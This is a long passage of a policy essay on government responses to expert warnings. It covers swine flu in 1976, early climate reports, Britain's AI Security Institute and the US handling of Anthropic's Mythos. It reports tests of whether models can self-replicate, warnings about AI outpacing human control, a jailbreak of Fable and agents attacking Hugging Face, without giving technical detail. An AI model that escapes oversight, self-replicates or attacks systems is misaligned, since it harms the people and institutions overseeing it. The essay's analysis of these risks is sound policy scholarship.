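The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not state or debate these figures at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine, because growing it takes months and requires large supplies of hens' eggs, and that officials should plan how to give it.

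David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a nine-page memorandum on 13 March. He called the situation "go or no go" and proposed immunising 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million. When the health secretary, David Mathews, heard that the probability of a pandemic was unknown, he decided that the government had to act. Mathews told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year, a claim Sencer had not made.

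On 24 March, President Ford met a group of scientists that included the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. He asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported the programme. He offered to hear doubts privately and waited in his office, but nobody told him of any. One scientist later regretted keeping quiet. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, 11 days after Sencer finished the memorandum and six weeks after the laboratory result. He signed the $135 million appropriation on 15 April.

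Carrying out the programme was much slower. Officials had hoped to begin vaccinating in the summer, but trials left them unsure about children's doses, and a dispute over who would pay for any injuries delayed the vaccine until Congress passed a special law. Vaccination began on 1 October. On 16 December officials suspended it to investigate reports linking the vaccine to Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes death. Mass vaccination never resumed, and no pandemic occurred.

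More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine by then, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Later studies put the added risk of Guillain–Barré at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 400 additional cases. Such a rare effect would have been very hard to detect in trials. Neustadt and Fineberg credit the programme's surveillance system, which was better than any before it, with tracking the effect once millions of people had received the vaccine.

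### Making vaccine and giving it

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for combining decisions on manufacture, planning, vaccination and surveillance in a single proposal, which applied the manufacturers' deadline to all of them. The egg supply set a real deadline for manufacturing the vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it into healthy people that autumn.

One adviser, the public health specialist Russell Alexander, asked at the March meeting at what point officials should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. He wanted the answer to depend on how far both the preparations and the disease had advanced. A reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered him. Alexander was not among the scientists who met Ford, because the White House aide drawing up the list did not know him and nobody else suggested him.

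The CDC's staff had a serious argument against stockpiling. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, while infection caused illness within days, and air travel could spread the virus across the country before clinics could respond. If people died while the vaccine sat in refrigerators, the public would be unlikely to forgive officials. A White House aide asked about postponing the decision on how to distribute the vaccine and got the same answer about air travel. Vice President Rockefeller suggested asking the army whether it could vaccinate the country within two to four weeks, but nobody followed this up.

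This argument justified having clinics ready, but not leaving out a later review. The southern hemisphere's winter fell between Ford's announcement and the first injections, and it passed without a swine flu pandemic. Officials could have agreed in March to review in August what had happened there. That evidence would not have ruled out an outbreak in the northern winter, but it would have been a good reason to reconsider.

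Government auditors told Congress in 1977 that a programme based on very limited scientific data should have fixed points for formal re-evaluation. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their report, Neustadt and Fineberg first discuss how officials can prepare for such a review. Besides setting a date, officials needed to decide beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

Explicit probabilities would have helped with that, but the advisers did not give their odds to the people making the decision. Suppose a pandemic had a 2 per cent chance of occurring and, if it occurred, a 2 per cent chance of being as severe as the one in 1918. With Mathews's figure of a million deaths, the expected toll would be 400. With 20 per cent for each, it would be 40,000, a hundred times higher. Either figure might have justified making the vaccine as insurance, but the lower one would make a much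 weaker case for injecting everyone after months without a new outbreak.

Neustadt and Fineberg found no evidence that Ford acted for electoral advantage. Several aides warned him that he would lose politically whatever happened. Sencer's memorandum, which one participant called "a gun to our head", created some of the urgency that made the decision so fast. It made refusal difficult because a leak would have shown that Ford had turned down expert advice to save money.

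### Carbon dioxide in 1965 and 1979

In November 1965, President Johnson's science advisers gave him a report on pollution with a long appendix on carbon dioxide. The oceanographer Roger Revelle led the group that wrote the appendix. Charles Keeling had been measuring the gas since 1958 and had found a steady rise. The advisers expected the air to contain about 25 per cent more of it by 2000, which they thought might be enough to change the climate noticeably.

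*Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a 1965 report to President Johnson, discussed only one remedy for warming, which was to make the Earth reflect more sunlight, perhaps by scattering bright particles over large areas of ocean. It estimated the cost at about $500 million a year. The report did not propose burning less coal or oil, so Johnson had no emissions plan to approve or refuse. Scientists continued their measurements, and no emissions programme followed.

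In 1979 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the forecasts. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gathered a small group of scientists at Woods Hole for a week in July. They compared several runs of climate models from two teams. One team's models showed about 2°C of warming when carbon dioxide doubled, and the other's showed nearly 4°C. Charney's group allowed roughly half a degree beyond each end and concluded that doubling would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, with a probable range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

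The Charney report's estimate has held up well. The UN's climate panel still gave the same range in 2013, and narrowed it to between 2.5 and 4°C in 2021. The report was much better scientifically than the forecasts of Soviet missiles or the theory of 11-year flu cycles. Yet it led to no limit on emissions and no deadline for the government to decide on one.

Charney's group also explained why warming would not feel urgent. The oceans absorb heat slowly and could delay the warming by decades, so by the time people noticed it clearly, they would already have committed themselves to more. A government that waited for an obvious threat, as Stalin had with the bomb, would act too late to prevent much of the warming.

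Carter's government was acting quickly on another energy problem. The Iranian revolution had disrupted oil supplies, and American drivers were queuing for petrol. On 15 July 1979, about a week before Charney's group met, Carter proposed a huge programme to make synthetic fuel, much of it from coal. In June 1980 Congress created a corporation to finance the programme, and in the same law ordered another study of carbon dioxide. Making and burning fuel from coal releases more carbon dioxide than using ordinary oil.

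The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that urgency determines speed. The synthetic fuel programme offered subsidies to companies and jobs to coal regions, whereas limits on emissions would have raised costs across the economy. American limits would also have achieved little if other countries had kept increasing their emissions. Press had asked Charney's group about the science, not policy, so its report contained no programme for Carter to authorise. Politicians could respond seriously to the report by paying for more research, as they did.

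### Urgency compared with evidence

| Case | What the assessment offered | The perceived danger or deadline | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, June 1942 | No bomb design or critical mass | Results needed during the war | Small reactor project |
| Soviet Union, September 1942 | Summary of the British findings | Invasion, but no bomb for years | Small research project, a year after the summary |
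| Soviet Union, August 1945 | Detailed secrets and proof that a bomb worked | An armed rival | Full programme within two weeks |
| United States, November 1957 | Warning based on few facts about Soviet missiles | Sputnik and a possible surprise attack | More missiles, but few shelters |
| United States, March 1976 | Possible pandemic, with no stated odds | Vaccine needed before winter | National programme in 11 days |
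| United States, 1979 | Careful estimate of warming, but no plan | Damage decades away | Further research |

Governments responded fastest when leaders saw a danger that a programme might meet in time, even when the evidence was thin, as in 1976. The Soviet decisions also suggest that danger mattered, because Stalin's government had much of the physics before it hurried. But danger alone was not enough. The German invasion slowed Soviet uranium research, and Speer refused a bomb because of Germany's own deadline. Fear of Germany did little to speed the American uranium project until the British supplied a definite proposal.

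Whether a government did something useful depended more on the quality of the assessment than on how urgent the matter seemed. Ford's swine flu vaccination programme moved quickly because nobody closely examined the odds of a pandemic, and forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were believed until satellites could check them. Speer had a good reason for refusing to pursue an atomic bomb, but he had no proper assessment and might as easily have been wrong.

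Six decisions cannot settle the question, especially since several are famous because the government was very fast or very wrong. Perceived urgency is also hard to measure fairly because historians usually infer it from what leaders did, so fast decisions will almost certainly look urgent. A fairer test needs evidence recorded before the decision, such as the probabilities that Ford's advisers kept to themselves or the date by which officials thought they had to act.

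## Britain's AI Security Institute as an assessor inside the state

Britain has had a permanent body for assessing AI since 2023, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British and American governments had no body that could judge the uranium question when it reached them, so each set up a committee.

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in writing that AI might advance beyond human control, and the next day he announced a new Cabinet committee. That looks even faster than Churchill's response to Cherwell's minute, which took three days. But Burnham announced no new money with the committee, and a cyberattack on a government department had alarmed ministers the week before.

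### Testers with a route to the prime minister

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a start-up within government, usually starts work on a model when a company gives it access, often before release. Its researchers run capability evaluations and compare the results with those of earlier models or human experts. They work with the company on any weaknesses they find and brief officials in Britain and allied countries. AISI also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants.

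AISI's staff already test new models, so the government doesn't have to recruit scientists after an alarm, as it did for the MAUD Committee. Their findings can also reach the prime minister quickly. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was also AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor as prime minister. For the uranium bomb, James Chadwick made the measurements and Cherwell told Churchill, but Leung could do both jobs.

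C. P. Snow's objection to Lindemann also applies to this arrangement, since an adviser who helps to run the tests is badly placed to catch mistakes in them. AISI reduces this risk by publishing some of its work, so outside scientists can criticise it. The MAUD report was secret, and only a small circle of people could criticise it.

Leung worries more about slowness than error. She told a reporter that what kept her up at night was "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions" that have to respond, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

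### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

The Star traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound consequences for jobs and national security. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he recalled.

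Sunak was hearing this from people who sold the technology, and he needed someone who could check their claims. His government's Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, began building a team that summer. Leung joined it from OpenAI. In its second progress report, the taskforce listed 11 partner organisations and promised to show its first research results on the opening day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

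Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, at the summit, which closed on 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the launch made the taskforce permanent after four months of building the first such team in any G7 government. Hogarth stayed as chair, and Sunak promised to invest in AI safety for the rest of the decade.

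Four months is quick for a new state body, but a team of testers is a fairly small commitment. AISI now has roughly $80 million a year, judging by *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV that puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million, an eighth of the British figure.

AISI's original task was to examine everything from biased models to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government defended its interest in the more disputed risks by quoting the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

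The Labour government narrowed this task. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and said it would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stressed how criminals and hostile groups might use AI, for example to make chemical weapons, attack computer networks or commit fraud. The directors' warning to Burnham 21 months later was mainly about losing control of AI.

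### The trends report of December 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first broad public account of its test results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. Its researchers compared models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. They also tested whether models could do simplified versions of AI research, or copy themselves onto other computers without human help.

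The *Frontier AI Trends Report* made no policy recommendations. The government said in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that it would use the findings to inform policy and guide its work with developers. In the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the debate.

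Ministers had no programme to approve or refuse after this report, much as Carter had none after the Charney report, so it would be unfair to call their response slow. This report was mainly useful as a baseline, because a finding that a new model is unusually dangerous means little unless somebody has tested earlier models in the same way.

### Mythos and the letter to business

AISI made such a finding in April 2026, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The trade magazine Computer Weekly reported that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said AISI's testers had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at hacking than every earlier model they had tested.

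Kendall and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats*, on 15 April (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and that new models could now do some of that work. They also cited AISI's estimate that capabilities were doubling every four months.

Kendall later said that AISI had evaluated the model earlier in April, so at most about two weeks passed between the tests and the letter. The finding was specific and recent, and companies could do something about the danger it described. But the letter required very little of the government. It committed no money and left the businesses that received it to defend themselves.

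The evaluation also interested other governments. At the end of April, Kendall said that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She promised that Britain would publish advice in July on evaluating models.

### Access that others can refuse

The companies whose models AISI most needs to test are mainly American, and they give it access voluntarily. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and a later Anthropic model, Fable, before their release. The next speaker raised an order from President Trump that had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). British testers have no protection against sudden American decisions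 like this.

The same minister described £1.6 billion of investment in Britain's AI industry, with £500 million for AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. That is many times AISI's annual budget, but it would take years to produce British models that could replace the American ones AISI studies, and might never do so.

A company can also withhold a model from AISI. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had done so with its latest model, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in Parliament. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier. The reply showed that AISI had not lost access to models in general, but it did not address the complaint about Anthropic's.

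AISI took much longer to arrange a meeting with MPs than to get a warning to the prime minister. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, on 7 September that it had requested a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite until that week. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, a Commons committee sent ministers a list of questions, which UK Parliament has published. The committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering a law.

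### Burnham's first months

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 with other priorities. On 24 July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a prime minister's AI taskforce under Lord Vallance, but the emphasis was on using AI to improve government.

By early September Burnham had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. He later admitted that he "had to be persuaded", and said that Narayan had raised his colleagues' understanding far above its level a few months before. The Budget then added £500 million to the £200 million from the previous Spending Review, for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

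The £500 million in the Budget is the largest commitment to testing and defence in the British record, and ministers made it before the directors' letter. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a press release of 1 December, does not break the sum down by purpose, so AISI's share could be large or small. The rest may pay for ordinary security work that schools and councils needed anyway.

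### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell signed the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated Sunday 29 November. Downing Street published it the following afternoon, while Burnham was making his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

Burnham read parts of it aloud. In the passages LBC quotes in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. They concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee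 and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain" about this.

They were firmer about existing safeguards, writing that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

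The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day, sets out the reasoning more clearly. AI systems already write code, repair research software and run experiments for the companies that make them. If better models do more of this work, they may help produce still better models. Models would then gain dangerous skills in hacking or biology sooner, perhaps before anyone had measured those skills or tested protections against them. But people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and progress could slow down as well as speed up.

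Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports some of the evidence, though it seems to combine the letter with the primer. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that each day produced the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow this growth, as could the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

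Much of this evidence came from the companies' own estimates. In April AISI had tested a model and reported what it could do, but in November its directors were forecasting what the companies' research might lead to, which testing a single model cannot establish. The companies also use their best models internally for months before release, so AISI may not see those models until late.

UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying a Politico report, says the directors warned in the letter that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. That warning made waiting for better evidence look dangerous, and the CDC's staff had used a similar argument against stockpiling swine flu vaccine. The argument may be right, but it makes a forecast hard to check, because a lack of clear signs is then very weak evidence against it. The passages that Burnham read out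 gave no probability, so the MPs could not tell whether "highly uncertain" meant one chance in three or one in fifty.

### What Burnham authorised and what he proposed

| Measure | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham | Announced on 30 November, without a budget |
| Investigation of the cyberattack and a review of every department's cyber defences | Ordered |
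| £500 million in the Budget | Committed before the letter |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |
| International standards written by AISI | Promised for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami |
| "Manchester Compact" on AI | Proposed for the G20 summit in November 2027 |
| Law on frontier models | Not announced |

Burnham could create the Cabinet committee and order the reviews on his own authority. A Cabinet committee can settle disputes between departments, which may speed up later decisions, but it is not yet a state programme because it has no money or staff to carry anything out. Roosevelt's first response to Einstein's letter was also a committee, and it achieved little for nearly two years.

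The Manchester Compact needs the agreement of other governments. In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, and Burnham wants its members to accept four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The technology should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Somebody still has to turn these aims into rules specific enough to establish whether a developer has broken them.

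The United States belongs to the G20, and President Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit, but he has no way to make the world act sooner. AISI's draft standards will arrive well before the summit, although Inc. Russia describes them as voluntary. On the day of Burnham's appearance, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

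The decision also appears to have taken at least several days, longer than the one-day response time suggests. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, and Downing Street says he had been talking to AISI over the same few days. The letter probably recorded what he had already heard, in time for an appearance before MPs. He wrote to the committee himself that evening, in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). Nobody has published the date on which AISI first warned him.

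### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In the week before the letter, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits and pensions, and the government took some of its services offline. Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature" of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. Investigators had not yet identified the attackers. Payments continued, and the government had found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

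He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may reflect victims and officials becoming quicker to suspect AI. The Bank of England had also warned about frontier models in the week of the attack.

Commentators gave the attack at least as much credit as the letter. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who wrote that it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised", and that this reflected poorly on him. The Financial Times said the week marked a significant shift for a prime minister who had treated AI as largely peripheral in July.

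The measures help somewhat to separate the two causes. The investigation, the review of departments' defences and a planned amendment to the cyber bill all respond to the DWP attack. The Cabinet committee and the Manchester Compact deal with AI that improves itself, which nobody has suggested the attackers used. Without AISI's advice, the attack would probably have led to little more than a cyber security programme.

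But the attack may well explain the timing. In Kingdon's terms, it opened a window, and AISI was ready with an explanation and some draft standards. The committee hearing's fixed date also mattered, because Burnham had to tell MPs something about an attack that was still disrupting a department. The trends report, published a year earlier when there was no crisis, produced no such burst of activity, but it was also less alarming and proposed no measures, so the comparison proves little. Narayan's promotion and the Budget money show that Burnham's government had begun to take AI more seriously before either event.

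### No law on frontier models

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill, which *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) blamed on competing priorities. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a later post by the blogger oliritchie, argued that the original case for a law had depended on what AI might one day do, and that Mythos had removed that excuse for not legislating.

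Burnham's announcements did not change this. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would increase the fines for poor security. The bill covers organisations that attackers might target, but contains little that applies to the companies that build the models. The amendment prompted by the DWP attack only commits ministers to review whether the rules should cover government services.

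Ministers have plausible reasons for caution. AISI depends on the goodwill of American companies, which might share less with a body that could punish them. A British law would also not stop work in California. But Anthropic's reported refusal in September suggests that this goodwill is already unreliable. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactic, told ITPro in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would give AISI a right to information it now has to request, but some companies might release their models in Britain later or not at all.

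## How the United States responded to a developer's own assessment

In April 2026 AISI gave British ministers its own assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. American officials got their first warning about the model from Anthropic, the company that built it. They alerted the largest banks on the day of Anthropic's announcement, but had no settled procedure for deciding what else to do. Over the next six months they cancelled and then signed an executive order, forced two models off the market and wrote testing rules that they kept secret. President Trump appointed a group to study the risks only after these steps.

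### Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, claimed that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, it said, Mythos had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

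Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's assessment. The programs' maintainers had already repaired the two flaws, so they knew whether the flaws were real. For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once Anthropic released the document, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the text had not changed since April. The MAUD Committee's claims were harder to verify. But the hashes could not support Anthropic's forecast that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would misuse them.

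Anthropic held the model back from general release. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. It promised up to $100 million of free use. The company started this defensive programme before the government acted. It offered to help officials assess the risks but did not ask them for money, a law or any particular decision.

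Some people distrusted the warning because it came from the model's developer. Calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises it, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more than a leading firm. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who in October 2025 dismissed Anthropic's safety campaign as "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". But AISI, which was not selling the model, also found in its tests that Mythos was better at hacking than any earlier model it had assessed.

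It is unclear when the government first received the assessment. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that it was already discussing the model with American officials, and Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) cites a source who said the company had briefed senior officials before the release. The dates of those briefings are not public, but response times counted from 7 April are probably too short.

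### A warning to the banks

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other large banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they arranged the meeting at short notice, though many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell has no doubt that the meeting reflected Anthropic's earlier talks with officials. That is likely, since Bessent and Powell would otherwise have had only hours to read the announcement and gather the bankers.

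The meeting was quick partly because it committed the government to nothing. Officials encouraged the banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and several began testing it within days. In May, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator were pausing some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their defences.

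Anthropic and the White House gave different reasons for withholding Mythos. On 7 April Anthropic wrote that it did not plan a general release, and that it first needed safeguards to block the most dangerous output of such models. On 10 April Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to withhold the model "until our officials have figured everything out". If Hassett was right, the government had an informal say over releases two months before it had any written process.

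The Federal Reserve had trouble following its own advice. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews, found that the central bank had no access to Mythos Preview for at least three months after the meeting. On 15 July its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, told senators that he was still asking for access. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. Semafor reported a week after the meeting that the Treasury was also seeking access, to look for flaws.

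Nobody has publicly explained the Federal Reserve's long wait. Anthropic chose the first users, but according to Lee the administration blocked an expansion of the scheme on 30 April. In June the company added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also bad, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models. Bessent and Powell could warn the banks on their own authority, but nobody seems to have been responsible for deciding which public bodies should get the model first.

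### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some guests were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation largely to a call that morning from Sacks, who had left his White House post in March. He reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary review of new models could become a licensing system and help China catch up.

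Others besides Sacks intervened. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Some officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office were sympathetic to their case, according to Semafor, while OpenAI supported the order. Trump told reporters he had postponed it because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. One of Axios's sources said he "just hates regulation". Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom had probably taken sides.

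Trump also faced pressure to sign the order. Bessent reportedly wanted it, and a few days earlier the activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory testing, which went well beyond the draft.

Trump signed the order on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic's announcement and 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order as narrower than the draft. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the draft nearly identical, and LaCasse identifies one significant change, a cut in the maximum government review period from 90 days to 30. The leaked draft already contained the clause ruling out compulsory licensing.

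The shorter period was a real concession, but it reduced the number of models government testers would have to examine at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month stretch in which companies released six models. At that rate, testers would have about two models to examine at any time with 30 days for each, instead of about six with 90 days, though they would have only a third of the time for each one.

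### What the order set up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is mostly about defending computer networks. Trump gave several departments 30 days to strengthen government systems and set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. He allowed 60 days for the part on testing frontier models.

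Every step of the testing was to be voluntary for developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and two government departments would build secret tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether a model still under development qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

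The order provided authority and named the responsible departments, but it included no new money. Trump told budget officials to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds available. The order therefore only partly counts as authorising a state programme, although departments may have paid for the work from their ordinary budgets.

Responsibility for the tests was also badly divided, and no single official ran AI testing as Groves had run the bomb project. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security had to design the tests jointly, after consulting several other offices. These included the Commerce Department's standards institute, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing models under voluntary agreements with companies. The center's head resigned in July after three months in the job. An industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury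 had in this area. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the Treasury's role may have reflected Bessent's influence after Mythos.

### Eighteen days of export controls

By June Anthropic had two newer models. Mythos 5 was an updated version for selected users, and Fable 5 was a public version with stronger safeguards. On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the letter imposing the ban at 5.21 p.m. and had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

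The government apparently acted on another company's warning. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. The concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do things that its safeguards should block. Amazon was one of the original partners in Project Glasswing and also sold access to Anthropic's models.

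Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said officials had described the evidence aloud but put no details in the letter. In the demonstration it reviewed, someone had used Fable to find a few minor, known flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that an administration official replied, in effect, that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. Both could be right, since Anthropic was describing what this jailbreak had achieved, while the official may have feared what a better one would make possible. Outsiders could not settle the question without seeing the government's evidence.

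The ban was awkward for American allies because it made Anthropic cut off their access to Mythos, which some had been using to look for weaknesses in their own critical systems. Hendrix notes that a week earlier the administration had issued a memorandum meant to stop any company from switching off an AI system that American forces depended on.

The United States eased its controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos for selected companies and agencies after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Zimmermann (2026), in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government, DW reports. Fable became available worldwide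 again on 1 July (Bove, 2026).

On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". By 8 July the administration had cleared a general release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government had not used export controls on OpenAI, but the company had just seen it use them on Anthropic.

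### A testing framework that nobody published

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026), and officials reportedly finished it early that month, so the administration at least came close to meeting its deadline. But the White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September and when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October.

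The government had good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to look safer than it was, and hackers might learn from them too. But it could have published the rest, such as what kind of model qualifies and who decides. Conner points out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether a company that followed it could still share a model with a foreign government. The answer to the last question directly affects AISI's access to American models.

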